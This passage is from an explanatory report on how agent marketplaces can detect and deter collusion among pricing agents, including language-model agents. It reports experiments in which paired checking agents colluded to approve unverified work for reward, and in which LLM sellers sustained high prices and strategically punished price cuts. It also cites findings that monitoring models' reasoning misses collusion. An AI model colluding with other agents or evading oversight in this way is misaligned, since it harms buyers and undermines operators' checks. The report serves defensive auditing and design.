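| Information about rivals' prices | Every seller sees every price | Some sellers can't see them, or buyers negotiate private discounts | Keppo and colleagues; much weaker with GPT-5-mini |
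| Speed of reaction | Rivals can respond before the next sale | One large job is available before rivals can respond | Patience condition |
| Sellers' goals | All pursue long-run profit | Some care only about current profit | Keppo and colleagues; a vague preference for early profit had no effect in Fish and colleagues' test |
| Pricing software | Same supplier, prompt or deterministic algorithm | Different kinds of algorithm, or constant random experiments | Tian; Douglas and colleagues |
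| Model size | Makes little difference | Makes little difference | Keppo and colleagues |
| Groups of customers | Few sellers in each group, or one seller always cheapest in each | Every seller competes for every group | Patience condition; Xu and colleagues |
| Messages between rivals | Private channel | No channel | *Emergent Price Fixing by LLM Auction Agents* |

The operator should fill in the list for each kind of job, because a large market can contain small ones. With 24 owners, the translation market as a whole looks fairly safe. But suppose only three of them accept German legal texts, all three can see one another's prices and update their own daily, and two use the same supplier's pricing agent. That part of the market has most of the features in the higher-risk column, so the operator should examine it first.

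## Setting matching and ranking rules that deter collusion

When an operator finds a part of its market where collusion looks likely, such as the three sellers of German legal translations, it can try to weaken the threat of a price war, which discourages sellers from cutting prices. It can separate the sellers, promote whichever one cuts its price, or help that seller keep some customers during a price war. It can also fine sellers that appear to be colluding.

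### Rematching rival sellers

A seller has reason to fear a price war only if it will face the same rival again. Suppose the platform pairs sellers to compete for jobs and keeps each pair together for the next round with probability q. If it splits a pair, those two sellers never compete again. Future profits from colluding then count only if the pair stays together, so the effective discount factor is q times δ. With δ = 0.95 and q = 0.5, it falls to 0.475, just below the 0.5 that two sellers of the same service need to keep their prices high.

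A real market soon runs out of new rivals. An owner in a market of 24 has 23 rivals, and if pairs last two rounds on average, it will have met them all after about 46 rounds. The platform could instead draw new pairs at random every round, so that two particular sellers meet with probability q each time. If their combined profit at the high price is P, an undercutter gains P/2 today and loses P/2 whenever it meets the same rival again. The two can sustain the high price if:

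q × δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 1

With δ = 0.95, this holds whenever q is above about 0.05. A q of 0.5 was low enough to deter collusion when separated sellers never met again, but here it is almost ten times too high.

When the platform pairs n sellers at random, q is 1/(n − 1). The minimum δ is then 1 − 1/n, the same as when all n sellers compete for every job, so collusion is equally hard to sustain under random pairing and open competition.

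Long gaps between meetings do little to deter collusion if the sellers' owners are patient. Two sellers that meet at regular intervals can collude as long as a profit one interval away is worth at least half as much to them as the same profit today. For a firm that values next year's profit at 90% of this year's, this holds for any interval up to about six and a half years.

Rematching also fails to deter collusion if every seller can look up who has cut prices. An undercutter's next rival can then punish it on the victim's behalf, which economists call community enforcement. With this punishment, the minimum δ for two sellers returns to 0.5, however often the pairs change. The persistent identities and public records that help buyers find careful sellers can also make community enforcement possible.

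A price war can even spread without any records. Suppose a seller that has been undercut starts undercutting everyone it meets. Among 24 owners in random pairs, roughly 2 are undercutting after the first round, 4 after the second, 7 after the third and 23 after the sixth. With δ = 0.95, the original undercutter earns at most about 4P before it runs out of rivals that still charge the high price, while keeping its own price high would have earned it 10P. This deters undercutting only if victims retaliate against sellers that did nothing to them, and some may be unwilling to.

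### Agents that carry habits to a new partner

Collusion between Q-learning sellers is fragile when a new rival arrives, because each seller has fitted its prices to the rival it trained with. Cahyono tested whether language-model agents are equally easy to separate. Pairs of agents checked each other's work under a rule they couldn't satisfy. He saved the memories of 45 pairs once each pair had broken the rule together twice, then continued each pair from that point under different conditions. The table shows how often both agents broke the rule in the episodes that followed.

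| Change | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, and the reward continues | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| The reward stops, and the agents know | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Each violation costs 10 points, without explanation | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| Each violation costs 10 points, and a message explains why | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| The reward stops, and both agents lose their memories | 0% | 0% | 0% |

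Cahyono also replaced one agent in each pair with a newcomer that had no memory of earlier episodes. After the reward stopped, the newcomer never accepted unverified work, so the pair's collusion ended. But the agent that stayed still accepted such work in 56% to 99% of its verdicts, depending on the model.

When the reward continued, the newcomer refused at first but often learned to accept. Collusion resumed within five episodes in 69 of 90 runs with a newcomer of a different model. The same combinations of models began colluding in only 38 of 90 runs when both agents were new, so the remaining agent's habit made collusion more likely to return.

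Wiping both memories stopped the collusion but didn't remove the reason for it. With the reward still in place, pairs with wiped memories colluded again within five episodes in 2 of 15 runs for GPT-6-Luna, 4 of 15 for Gemini and all 15 for DeepSeek. Deleting only the chat, the private notes or the reasons for past verdicts was usually not enough either. Letting the agents send complete logs, which removed the cause of the collusion, was more reliable.

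It is an open question whether language-model sellers carry high prices to a new rival in the same way. Cahyono piloted a market with two price-setting sellers and an auction with several buyers and sellers, but neither gave a usable test because new agents didn't start out competing. Cahyono therefore couldn't tell a persistent habit from an agent's ordinary behaviour. An operator could look for such habits in its own pilot by comparing the prices new sellers set when they face experienced rivals with the prices they set when they face other new sellers. If it finds such habits, it can wipe its own agents' memories but not those of its customers' agents.

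### Ranking sellers by price

A platform can also make price cuts more rewarding by showing sellers to more buyers when they cut their prices. Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest (2023) studied such rules in *Platform Design When Sellers Use Pricing Algorithms*. The detailed results here come from an earlier version (Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest, 2020) and may differ from the published ones.

The simplest rule shows buyers only the cheapest sellers. In theory, this works well if the sellers are already competing, since each cuts its price to cost so that it will be shown. Buyers lose some choice but still gain overall if the platform shows more than about 37% of the sellers. But if the sellers are patient enough to collude, they can all charge the same high price and share the exposure. That price is somewhat lower than it would be without the rule, but not enough to make up for the lost choice.

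A second rule also uses past prices. The cheapest seller gets the exposure and keeps it in the next period unless it raises its price or a rival undercuts it by more than a set margin.

Suppose the two translation sellers both charge 4, and the platform shows buyers only one of them. The seller on display does four jobs a day at a profit of 3 each, earning 12, so if the two take turns, each averages 6 a day. At a price of 2, the seller on display would do eight jobs at a profit of 1 each, earning 8. Under the simple rule, a seller that cuts its price to 2 can lose its place the next day to a rival that charges slightly less. With a margin of 1, the rival would have to charge less than 1, which is below the cost of the job. The price-cutter can therefore earn 8 a day instead of 6 for as long as it likes, so the sellers can't keep the price at 4 however patient they are.

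Johnson and colleagues tested both rules on two Q-learning sellers with a δ of 0.95. The table compares each rule with showing every buyer both sellers. Consumer surplus is the value buyers get beyond what they pay. Under the simple rule, every buyer saw only one seller. For the rule that uses past prices, the figures are for the share of buyers that gave the best result, either 96% or 99%.

| Products | Simple rule: price | Simple rule: consumer surplus | Past-price rule: price | Past-price rule: consumer surplus |
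|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairly distinct | −7% | −7% | −18% | +25% |
| Very similar | −8% | +35% | −15% | +75% |

The simple rule was also less reliable. In tests where 70% of buyers saw only one seller, the researchers varied how fast the sellers learned and how long they experimented. When products were fairly distinct, the simple rule raised consumer surplus in 13% of cases with two sellers and in none with three. The rule that used past prices raised it in 68% of cases with two sellers and 98% with three. In the published article, Johnson and colleagues explain that such rules disrupt the algorithms' ability to take turns and split the profits.

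The past-price rule has several weaknesses:

- When every buyer saw only one seller, most of the benefit disappeared. The hidden seller sold nothing whatever it charged, so it had no way to learn that a lower price would help.
- A wide margin caused a similar problem, because many different prices earned the same profit.
- Sellers that weren't tracking which of them held the protected place responded less well. When the researchers added this information, the best gain for fairly distinct products rose from 25% to 50%.
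- A newcomer with lower costs has to beat the protected seller by the full margin before buyers can see it.
- When δ was 0.99, the highest value tested, the rule didn't help buyers at all. Sellers that change prices daily may be more patient than that.

The last result shows that learning algorithms can depart far from the theory, in which a suitable margin prevents collusion at any level of patience. An operator should therefore test a ranking rule on the agents it will apply to, and tell the agents' owners how the rule works.

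### Letting the platform learn a rule

In *Learning to Mitigate AI Collusion on Economic Platforms*, Brero, Lepore and colleagues (2022) trained an algorithm to choose the ranking rule. It set a maximum price and displayed every seller at or below it, so the rule didn't have to reduce buyers' choice. In each training round, two Q-learning sellers first adapted to the rule for 50,000 steps. The algorithm then received a score based on consumer surplus over the next 30 steps. This delay mattered because versions that scored the rule at every step did no better than the past-price rule above.

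The learned rules brought consumer surplus close to the maximum and clearly beat both of Johnson and colleagues' rules. Both sellers stayed on display and charged about 1.24, the lowest of five available prices that covered their cost of 1. The method worked equally well when the platform couldn't see inside the sellers' algorithms.

A fixed maximum price can fail if sellers' costs change. When Brero and colleagues raised the sellers' cost from 1 to 1.38 or 1.67, a fixed maximum left buyers with no surplus because no seller could afford to meet it. They got much better results from a maximum that varied with the sellers' current prices, after training it with random prices in 40% of the scored steps. But a variable maximum is also risky, because sellers that raise their prices together can look like sellers whose costs have gone up.

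All of these tests used two sellers with the same cost. On a platform with varied jobs, the operator would need to estimate a reasonable price for each kind, and an estimate that was too low would drive careful sellers away.

### Pooling buyers

Buyers can weaken a price war by promising some of their business to the seller that starts it. Banerjee (2026), in *Interpreting and Countering Collusion in Deep-Learning Pricing Algorithms*, calls this an order-book mechanism. The platform or an independent company collects buyers' promises to purchase at a price well below the recent one. It offers these orders to the sellers as a single block, and the qualifying seller with the lowest price gets the block for a fixed period. All other sales continue as usual.

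In Banerjee's example, petrol stations have recently charged 1.80, and a block of orders must be at least 0.24 cheaper. Buyers commit half their demand for five periods at 1.56. Each unit costs the station 1, so the committed orders earn 0.56 per unit. If a price war would otherwise leave the station with a profit of 0.20 per period, it now earns:

0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.56 = 0.38

With δ = 0.95, the protection is worth about 0.77 over the five periods. Collusion can last only if the price war would have cost the station at least about 0.77 more than it gained by cutting its price.

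Banerjee tested the pooling mechanism on pairs of sellers that used neural networks to learn their prices. The competitive price was 1.4729. Without the mechanism, the average price was 1.6461, which is 11.75% above the competitive price. Sellers trained with the mechanism charged about 1.5647, or 6.23% above the competitive price, so the mechanism closed 47% of the gap between the average and competitive prices. It closed 35.6% of the gap when the sellers had different costs.

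To find out why, he started both sellers at a high price and made one undercut the other. The cut lost money overall without the mechanism but made money with it, because the committed orders weakened the other seller's retaliation. The sellers had no information about the order book and learned only from its effect on their profits.

Banerjee argues that pooling suits goods that people buy repeatedly, such as petrol and generic medicines. Unless the buyers first agree on a standard job, pooling is harder to use for translations, because one page of legal text may take much longer than another. A seller that fixes its price in advance risks a rise in its costs, so the block's price could follow a published cost index, such as the price of computing.

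Buyers will commit only if they expect to pay more otherwise, so the platform can't easily lock them into a bad price when the market is already competitive. But for the same reason, buyers may stop signing up once the mechanism has lowered prices, and sellers could then raise them again.

### Fining sellers that seem to collude

Matching and ranking rules change what sellers earn without anyone having to accuse them of collusion. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) tested a more direct approach on pairs of firms run by language models. The firms in each pair chose how much of two goods to produce, and the price of each good fell as its total output rose. They could avoid competing if each specialised in a different good.

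The researchers compared three arrangements, running each 90 times. In the first, the firms had no rules about collusion. In the second, their prompts included a ban on colluding and dividing the market. In the third, an outside program monitored the firms' output and issued penalties according to a "governance graph", a public list of the states a firm can be in and the permitted moves between them. A firm could go from active to warned, fined and suspended, and could return to good standing by competing again.

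| Outcome | No rules | Written ban | Outside enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average collusion score (0 to 4) | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Average total profit | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

Enforcement lowered the collusion score for all six combinations of models. The written ban made little difference overall, and pairs of GPT-5 Mini agents scored higher with it (3.60) than without it (2.93). An operator therefore shouldn't rely on an instruction not to collude, at least with models like these.

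The penalties had to be large. Fines started at 35% of a firm's profit for the round and rose to 75% and then 100%. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues reason that a penalty deters collusion if its size multiplied by the chance of receiving it at least equals the extra profit from colluding. For each translation seller, that extra profit is 2 of a total profit of 6.

| Fine as a share of profit | Amount | Chance of a fine needed to deter collusion |
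|---|---|---|
| 35% | 2.1 | 95% |
| 75% | 4.5 | 44% |
| 100% | 6 | 33% |

The program also intervened often, issuing 303 warnings and 427 fines but only 12 suspensions. It warned or penalised at least one firm in 81 of the 90 runs.

It is less clear how much buyers gained. The collusion score measures how specialised the firms are and how much of each good comes from one firm, and the program used the same two measures to decide which firms to penalise. Firms could therefore have avoided fines by spreading their output more evenly without competing much harder. Total profit was 16% lower than with no rules, but the fines may account for part of the drop. Fines can also punish a firm that specialises for a good reason, such as a translation company that is better at German.

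### How fees affect the platform's choice of rules

A platform that earns more when prices are high may not want rules that deter collusion. In *Algorithmic Collusion or Competition*, Xu, Lee and Tan (2023) simulated three Q-learning sellers on a platform that showed each buyer two of them. They used real shopping data to estimate how buyers search and choose, then compared ranking systems with different goals.

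| Goal of the ranking | Average price | Sellers' revenue | Benefit to buyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest revenue | 2.38 | 0.258 | 0.37 |
| None (random display) | 1.66 | 0.216 | 0.48 |
| Greatest benefit to buyers | 0.91 | 0.117 | 0.65 |

When the platform ranked sellers to maximise revenue, a seller that cut its price was shown less often. If the others kept their prices high, displaying the cheaper seller brought in less revenue, so the system favoured the others. The price-cutter lost sales until it raised its price again, which meant the other sellers didn't need to punish it by starting a price war.

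Platforms that take a share of each sale usually aim to maximise revenue, according to Foster School of Business' *When AI Algorithms Conspire*. Charging a flat fee instead can change that goal. In the translation example, a 10% commission earns the platform the same amount at either price. A flat fee of 0.2 per job would earn it 1.6 at the low price and 0.8 at the high one, giving it a reason to want low prices. The sellers might pass some of the fee on to buyers.

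A platform that earns a commission may still favor low prices if they attract more buyers. Johnson and colleagues calculated how strong this effect would have to be for their past-price rule to leave revenue unchanged. With two sellers of very similar products, each 1% rise in consumer surplus had to bring in about 0.3% more buyers, compared with 2% more for fairly distinct products. A platform is therefore more likely to adopt the rule voluntarily when its sellers offer similar products.

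A platform that ranks sellers to maximise buyers' benefit can still show too many of them. In Xu and colleagues' simulations of such a ranking, the benefit was 0.55 when the platform showed one seller, 0.65 when it showed two and 0.61 when it showed all three. When it showed all three, it could no longer hide an expensive seller, and prices rose. However, showing all three was best when the products differed only in price and quality, not in how well they suited particular buyers.

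Bar-Isaac and Shelegia (2025), in *Ranking algorithms, learning, and pricing*, also show that ranking sellers by their past sales can have the same effect as a contract that forbids them to charge less off the platform. A translation seller that offered regular clients a discount by email would record fewer sales on the platform and fall in the ranking. An operator that wants buyers to benefit from competition should check that its ranking doesn't penalise such discounts.

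### Keeping supply teams together and reshuffling their rivals

Rematching everyone would also break up the relationships an operator wants. The checking agents need an effective discount factor of at least 1/3 to sustain direct reciprocity. With δ = 0.95, keeping each pair together with probability 0.5 lowers the effective discount factor to 0.475, so the agents can still sustain checking. But in the original example with two translation sellers, where the undercutter couldn't win every customer, the sellers also need only 1/3 to keep their price at 4. Any rematching rate that ended their collusion would also end the checking if it applied to both.

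The operator can avoid this by using different rules for partners and rivals. The following design is an inference from the calculations in this section, and none of the experiments described here has tested it.

Suppose 24 translators, each with a different owner, work with 24 editors. A translator and an editor form a team and check each other's work, with b = 3 and c = 1. In each round, the teams compete in pairs for jobs, and buyers always choose the cheaper team. The table shows the minimum δ for each kind of cooperation if agents remember everyone they have met but can't learn about anyone else.

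| Arrangement | Minimum δ for checking | Minimum δ for a high price | Result if δ is 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed partners, fixed rivals | 0.33 | 0.50 | Checking and collusion |
| Reshuffled partners, reshuffled rivals | 0.92 | 0.96 | Neither |
| Fixed partners, reshuffled rivals | 0.33 | 0.96 | Checking only |

In the second row, a translator has only a 1 in 24 chance of meeting the same editor in any later round. Skipping a check saves 1 now but loses 2 at each later meeting with that editor, so checking is worthwhile only if δ/(1 − δ) is at least 12. Keeping the teams together removes that problem without making it easier for rival teams to collude.

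The number of teams bidding for each job also matters. This table assumes that a team faces a price war whenever it meets a rival it has undercut.

| Teams bidding for each job | Minimum δ with fixed rivals | Minimum δ with reshuffled rivals |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.96 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.92 |
| 6 | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| 12 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| 24 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

With six bidders, an undercutter gives five rivals a reason to retaliate and will probably meet at least one of them in the next round. The platform should therefore invite either two teams at random or all of them. Inviting all of them is safer if the operator isn't sure it can keep reputations from spreading, because with only two bidders the minimum could fall back to 0.5.

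To keep rival teams from learning each other's reputations, the platform could show buyers each team's quality record but hide the teams' names and past bids from their rivals. No editor should work for two competing teams, since it could pass information between them. The platform's checkers should stay outside the teams and review their work at random, because a translator and an editor that know each other well might learn to overlook each other's mistakes.

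The design does little to deter collusion among the German legal sellers. With only three owners, reshuffling the pairs raises the minimum δ from 0.5 to 0.67, still well below 0.9. The operator could recruit more sellers for this work or pool the buyers' orders. It would also need those measures if owners were patient enough to plan years ahead, because no arrangement in either table prevents collusion when δ is above 0.96.

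## Checking a running platform for collusion

Even with good matching and ranking rules, an operator may find that prices in part of its market look high. Collusion is one possible cause, but the sellers' costs may have risen, or their agents may be bad at setting prices. An index can measure how high the prices are, but the operator needs an experiment to find out why.

### The collusion index

The usual measure places the observed price between two benchmarks:

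Collusion index = (observed price − competitive price) / (monopoly price − competitive price)

The index is 0 at the competitive price and 1 at the monopoly price. In the two-seller market that most of these experiments use, those prices are 1.473 and 1.925. In Banerjee's test of pooled orders, sellers charged an average of 1.6461 without the mechanism, for an index of 0.38, and 1.5647 with it, for an index of 0.20.

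Some researchers calculate the index from profits instead of prices. *Market Signal Injection* (2026) does this, and cautions that the index summarises outcomes and doesn't establish an intent to collude. The two versions can give different results. In *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026), markets where every seller used a GPT model had an average price of 2.62, far above the monopoly price of 2.05. Their price index was 1.78, but their profit index was among the lowest in the study because the sellers charged more than the most profitable price. An auditor who looked only at profits could have mistaken these markets for competitive ones.

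On a real platform, the operator rarely knows either benchmark. Both depend on the sellers' costs and on how demand changes with price. Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner (2026) point out in *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* that researchers know these in a simulation but not in the field. Small errors in a benchmark can change the index substantially. If an operator set the competitive price in Banerjee's market 5% too high, the index would fall from 0.38 to 0.26, and if it set the price 5% too low, the index would rise to 0.47.

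Instead of estimating the competitive price, one can compare the market with similar markets. The research on German petrol stations did this by comparing stations with and without a local competitor. But sellers with fewer rivals charge more even without colluding. In Keppo and colleagues' market, the competitive price is 12% higher with two sellers than with five.

The operator could also run the sellers' agents in a copy of the market and tell them that only current profit counts. Keppo and colleagues found that pairs of short-sighted agents charged almost exactly the competitive price. The difference between an agent's normal price and its price when short-sighted is a rough estimate of how much its concern for the future raises prices. This works only for agents that price sensibly when they have no reason to collude, so the operator should first try the agents in a test market whose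 competitive price it knows.

### Forcing a seller to cut its price

If the threat of a price war keeps prices high, nobody undercuts and the price war never happens. Ordinary price records may therefore contain no sign of the threat, and an auditor has to cause a price cut to see whether the other agents retaliate.

Suppose the auditor makes one of the two translation sellers cut its price from 4 to 2 for one day. The seller earns 7 instead of 6 that day. If its rival charges 2 the next day, the seller earns 3 instead of 6, so it loses 2 overall. If the rival ignores the cut, the seller gains 1 overall, and nothing is enforcing the high price.

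A seller that cares only about today's profit usually lowers its price when a competitor does, so a rival's price cut isn't necessarily punishment. In the pricing game studied in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (Tran and Yu, 2026), such a seller cuts its own price by 29% to 44% of the competitor's cut. The auditor has to subtract this ordinary reaction when measuring punishment. *Persistent Partners Raise Prices Among Learning Agents* (Arslan, Kim and Xiao, 2026) did so for sellers that could see each other's prices, and found that the ordinary reaction accounted for a third to a half of what had looked like punishment.

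Correlations with past prices have the same weakness. Fish and colleagues treated a correlation between a seller's price and its rival's previous price as evidence of punishment. Tran and Yu found the same correlation with a model they had told to consider only the current period, so punishment would have served no purpose.

### An audit of pricing and trading agents

Tran and Yu's October 2026 audit covered two markets. The first was the two-seller pricing game. In the second, two traders privately learn an asset's value in each period and place orders, while others trade at random. A market maker sees only the total of all orders and sets the price from it, so a large order moves the price against the trader who placed it. The two informed traders can collude by both trading less. If they compete, each orders 0.71 units per unit of the asset's value. They earn the most together by ordering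 0.53 each, which raises their profits by an eighth.

The researchers tested Q-learning agents, thirteen language models that had only a prompt, and small language models that they trained by reinforcement learning. In the pricing game, they trained the small models against one of three kinds of rival:

- a copy of the same model
- a tit-for-tat seller
- a "cheater", which undercut the monopoly price by 10% to 25% in about half of all periods, and which only a costly price war could stop for a while

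To test an agent, Tran and Yu copied a running market, including every agent's history and the random draws still to come. In the copy, they forced one agent to deviate for a single period, then let both versions continue. Suppose both sellers charge 1.81 and the deviator drops to 1.63. If the rival then charges 1.63 in the copy and 1.81 in the original, it has matched the whole cut, and its response is 1. For the trained pairs, they counted high prices as enforced if the rival responded more than a short-sighted seller would and a 10% cut lost the deviator money.

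They also checked the test itself on agents told to punish deviations, and those agents did respond to deviations, as expected. In another check, they multiplied the currency unit by ten. Sellers that understand their market should then charge ten times as much, whether they compete or collude, so the index should stay the same. The index changed in six of seven tests on prompted pricing agents, which suggests that those agents were following habits tied to particular numbers.

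The table shows typical results from the pricing game. The two sellers in each pair were the same kind of agent.

| Sellers | Price index | Response to a price cut | Did the cut pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.73 | 1.30 | No |
| Small model trained against its own copy | 0.06 | 0.00 | Unclear |
| Small model trained against tit-for-tat | 1.17 | 0.00 | Yes |
| Small model trained against the cheater | 1.16 | 1.00 | No |
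| GPT-5.2, prompted only | 1.23 | 1.01 | Unclear |

The third and fourth rows have almost the same prices and profits, but for different reasons. The model trained against tit-for-tat had learned that undercutting doesn't pay. Two copies of it charged twice their cost, but neither would have punished a price cut. The model trained against the cheater had learned to match price cuts. Two copies of it also charged twice their cost, and a seller that cut its price by 10% lost money.

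High prices often came without punishment. In the next table, a run has high prices if two copies of the trained agent had a price index of at least 0.5.

| Agent and training rival | Runs | High prices | High prices with punishment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B against tit-for-tat | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Other models against tit-for-tat | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen3-0.6B against the cheater | 9 | 7 | 4 |
| The same, with a different training algorithm | 3 | 3 | 3 |
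| Larger Qwen3 models against the cheater | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| Llama-3.2-1B against the cheater | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Qwen3-0.6B against other cheating rivals | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| Q-learning against the cheater | 50 | 14 | 10 |

Of the 18 runs with high prices in the language-model rows, 10 had punishment. The enforcement was also weak. In pairs trained against the cheater, price cuts of up to 5% were profitable even though the rival matched them, while cuts of 20% lost money.

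None of these language models learned to start the price war that would have stopped the cheater, because they hardly ever sampled it. Each Qwen3-0.6B run sampled it between 5 and 23 times in roughly 40,000 replies to cheating. When the researchers forced a price war in one reply in ten during training, the model learned to start one, but in three of four runs it did so only in situations like those where they had forced it.

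The trading market produced an even clearer case of collusive-looking results without punishment. Two Q-learning traders closed 86% of the gap between competing and colluding, yet either could earn more by trading more, and the other did not react when it did. Random noise had made some large orders look unprofitable, so the traders stopped placing them.

Only one of the nine prompted pricing agents, GPT-5.2, punished rivals for cutting prices. It matched 10% cuts in full, but reached stable, cartel-like prices in just two of eight sessions. In another session, the sellers settled so far above the monopoly price that they earned only 61% of the competitive profit. The matching seems to have been strategic. When the researchers rebuilt one of the cartel-like sessions and told the model that only the current period counted, it matched about 40% of a cut, as a short-sighted seller would.

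Reading what agents write is a poor substitute for this test. Open-weight pricing agents mentioned price wars or retaliation in up to 16% of their responses but never retaliated. Lee and Park (2026), in *Faithful yet Collusive*, found that three frontier models all charged more than the competitive price, whether there were two sellers or three, and argue that monitoring the models' reasoning cannot detect collusion.

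The trained models had at most four billion parameters, so these counts don't estimate how often today's agents punish. A one-period price cut can also miss agents that punish only larger or longer cuts. A platform usually can't copy its customers' agents, but it could ask the owners to put them in a replica of the market. It could also run its own seller that cuts its price at random times in some markets and not in similar ones. If rivals' responses have a standard deviation of 0.5, twenty independent cuts would measure the average response to within about 0.23, which is enough to tell a full match from an ordinary reaction of 0.4.

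### High prices that nobody enforces

Researchers disagree about whether high prices without punishment are collusion. Bichler and colleagues quote both sides in their 2026 paper. The economist Joseph Harrington defines collusion by its strategies, which reward a firm for keeping its price high and punish it for undercutting. Ibrahim Abada and co-authors reply that high prices harm consumers, whatever produces them. Keppo and colleagues also favour judging outcomes, and call it the only feasible approach because nobody can see how a language model reaches its decisions. Tran and Yu's audit weakens the argument about feasibility, since an auditor can observe how an agent reacts without looking inside it.

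Arslan and colleagues give a good reason not to look only for punishment. They randomly assigned sellers that used a Q-learning module to set prices either to keep one rival throughout training or to get new rivals repeatedly. Keeping the same rival raised average profits over training by 27% of the gap between competitive and monopoly profits, and profits were higher in all 20 paired runs.

In half of the runs, the sellers couldn't see each other's prices, so they had no way to punish a price cut. Prices still rose, and the increase lasted until the end of training. When sellers could see each other's prices, the increase was no longer clear by the end. Prices may have risen because two sellers that learn together tend to earn well at the same moments, so both come to overvalue whatever they were charging then. Untrained Qwen2.5 models showed a similar effect when prices were hidden, but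 two other families of models did not.

Under the definition used here, tacit collusion requires agents to react to one another, so these prices are harmful but not collusive. An operator that wants to protect buyers should act in either case, but it needs to know the cause to choose a remedy. If sellers punish price cuts, promising orders to the seller that undercuts can weaken the threat of punishment. That promise would do little about agents that charge twice their cost out of habit, but their owners may only need to change a prompt. Reshuffling rivals may help even when they can't see each other's prices.

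### Auditing each seller's conduct

An auditor can also examine one seller at a time. Arslan and colleagues describe two proposals for doing this. Harrington would test a pricing algorithm for rewards and punishments, as Tran and Yu did. Jason Hartline and co-authors would measure the seller's regret, which is roughly how much more it could have earned with different prices, given what its rivals charged.

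Suppose both translation sellers charge 4 for 100 days. Each earns 600 but would have earned 700 by charging 2 while its rival stayed at 4. The difference, 100 or 1 per day, is the seller's regret. If both charge 2, each earns 4 a day and would have earned only 3 by charging more, so neither has regret. This calculation leaves out how the rival would have reacted, so it catches a seller that keeps its price high for fear of a price war. According to Arslan and colleagues, a check for profitable price changes also flags most of the high prices in their runs with hidden rivals.

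Testing for regret can also produce false alarms, because a seller that misjudges demand can have high regret without colluding. To calculate regret, the auditor needs the seller's costs and an estimate of how much the seller would have sold at other prices. The auditor can get this estimate from the seller's own price experiments if there are enough of them.

An operator might instead approve certain pricing algorithms in advance. Bichler and colleagues studied a class of algorithms that almost never choose a price with clearly lower average earnings than another. They proved that these algorithms reach the competitive price, or one next to it, in several standard markets with identical sellers. In their experiments with simple learning algorithms, high prices lasted only when a few sellers all used the same version of certain methods. The proof doesn't cover language-model agents, so an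 operator would still need to test those.

### Testing agents that check each other

The auditor can test agents that review work by planting faults in that work and counting how many the reviewers accept. A reviewer's accuracy on ordinary work isn't enough, because when most of the work is good, as in Luo and colleagues' runs, a reviewer that approves everything will usually be right.

The auditor also needs a comparison, because a checker can miss faults without colluding. When Cahyono let colluding agents exchange complete evidence, he also tested agents whose memories he had wiped. The wiped agents accepted none of the faulty work, and the colluding agents accepted almost none of it.

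The following hypothetical results show how an operator could use planted faults to narrow down the cause.

| Faults accepted from its regular partner | From a stranger | From a stranger, after a memory wipe | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 5% | 5% | The checker favours its partner |
| 30% | 30% | 5% | The checker has learned not to check |
| 30% | 30% | 30% | The checker is weak, or its instructions encourage approval |

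Cahyono's agents were closest to the second row, because they kept accepting unverified work from newcomers. When he took agents that had mostly rejected work and changed the rule to allow summaries as evidence, they accepted work in 88 of their first 90 verdicts, so they weren't simply repeating their past verdicts.

The more faults the operator plants, the more confident it can be in a checker that catches them all. If a checker catches all 30 planted faults, the operator can be 95% confident that the checker misses fewer than about one in ten. The faulty work should look like ordinary work, and the platform has to remove it before it reaches a client.

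Wiping agents' memory is less useful for testing sellers, because new agents may not start out competing, as in Cahyono's market pilots. Agents told to consider only current profit are a better comparison for sellers.

### What competition law covers

American competition law mainly targets agreements. Section 1 of the Sherman Act and California's Cartwright Act prohibit agreements to fix prices, rig bids or divide a market, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *California’s Antitrust Law Amendments Kick In, Targeting Algorithmic Pricing*. Two sellers that only watch and match each other's prices have made no agreement. In their 2025 survey, Bichler and colleagues note that tacit collusion learned by algorithms is legal in most jurisdictions if the firms don't explicitly communicate. They contrast this with a British case in which online poster sellers used simple pricing algorithms to carry out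 a cartel on Amazon. So if a forced price cut reveals punishment, that does not by itself prove a crime.

Shared software is riskier, as the RealPage case shows. RealPage sells software that recommends rents to landlords. The Justice Department alleged that the software used competing landlords' private data to set rents and had features that limited price decreases. Under the settlement proposed in November 2025, RealPage must stop using competitors' private data when it sets rents, and it can train its models on such data only if the data are at least 12 months old. It must also remove or redesign the features that limited price decreases, stop surveying landlords for sensitive information and accept a court-appointed monitor.

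A federal judge in North Carolina approved the Justice Department's deal with RealPage in May 2026 (Dixon, 2026, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*). RealPage did not have to admit wrongdoing (WSOC-TV). A group of states has since argued that the federal deal doesn't end their own claims (Law360, *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*). In a separate case brought by renters, a court in Tennessee approved settlements worth nearly $360 million (Strupp, 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*).

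An agent marketplace could also become a hub that passes information between rivals. Showing everyone the same public prices is different from what the Justice Department alleged, but offering sellers a pricing tool that drew on one another's private bids would bring the translation platform much closer to it.

California's law on shared pricing tools, AB 325, took effect on 1 January 2026. According to Troutman Pepper Locke, it covers any pricing method that two or more people use and that relies on competitors' data, including public data. Using or distributing such a tool is illegal if it is part of an agreement to restrain trade, or if someone coerces another person to adopt its recommendations. According to Paul Weiss, the law doesn't affect a firm's own proprietary tool.

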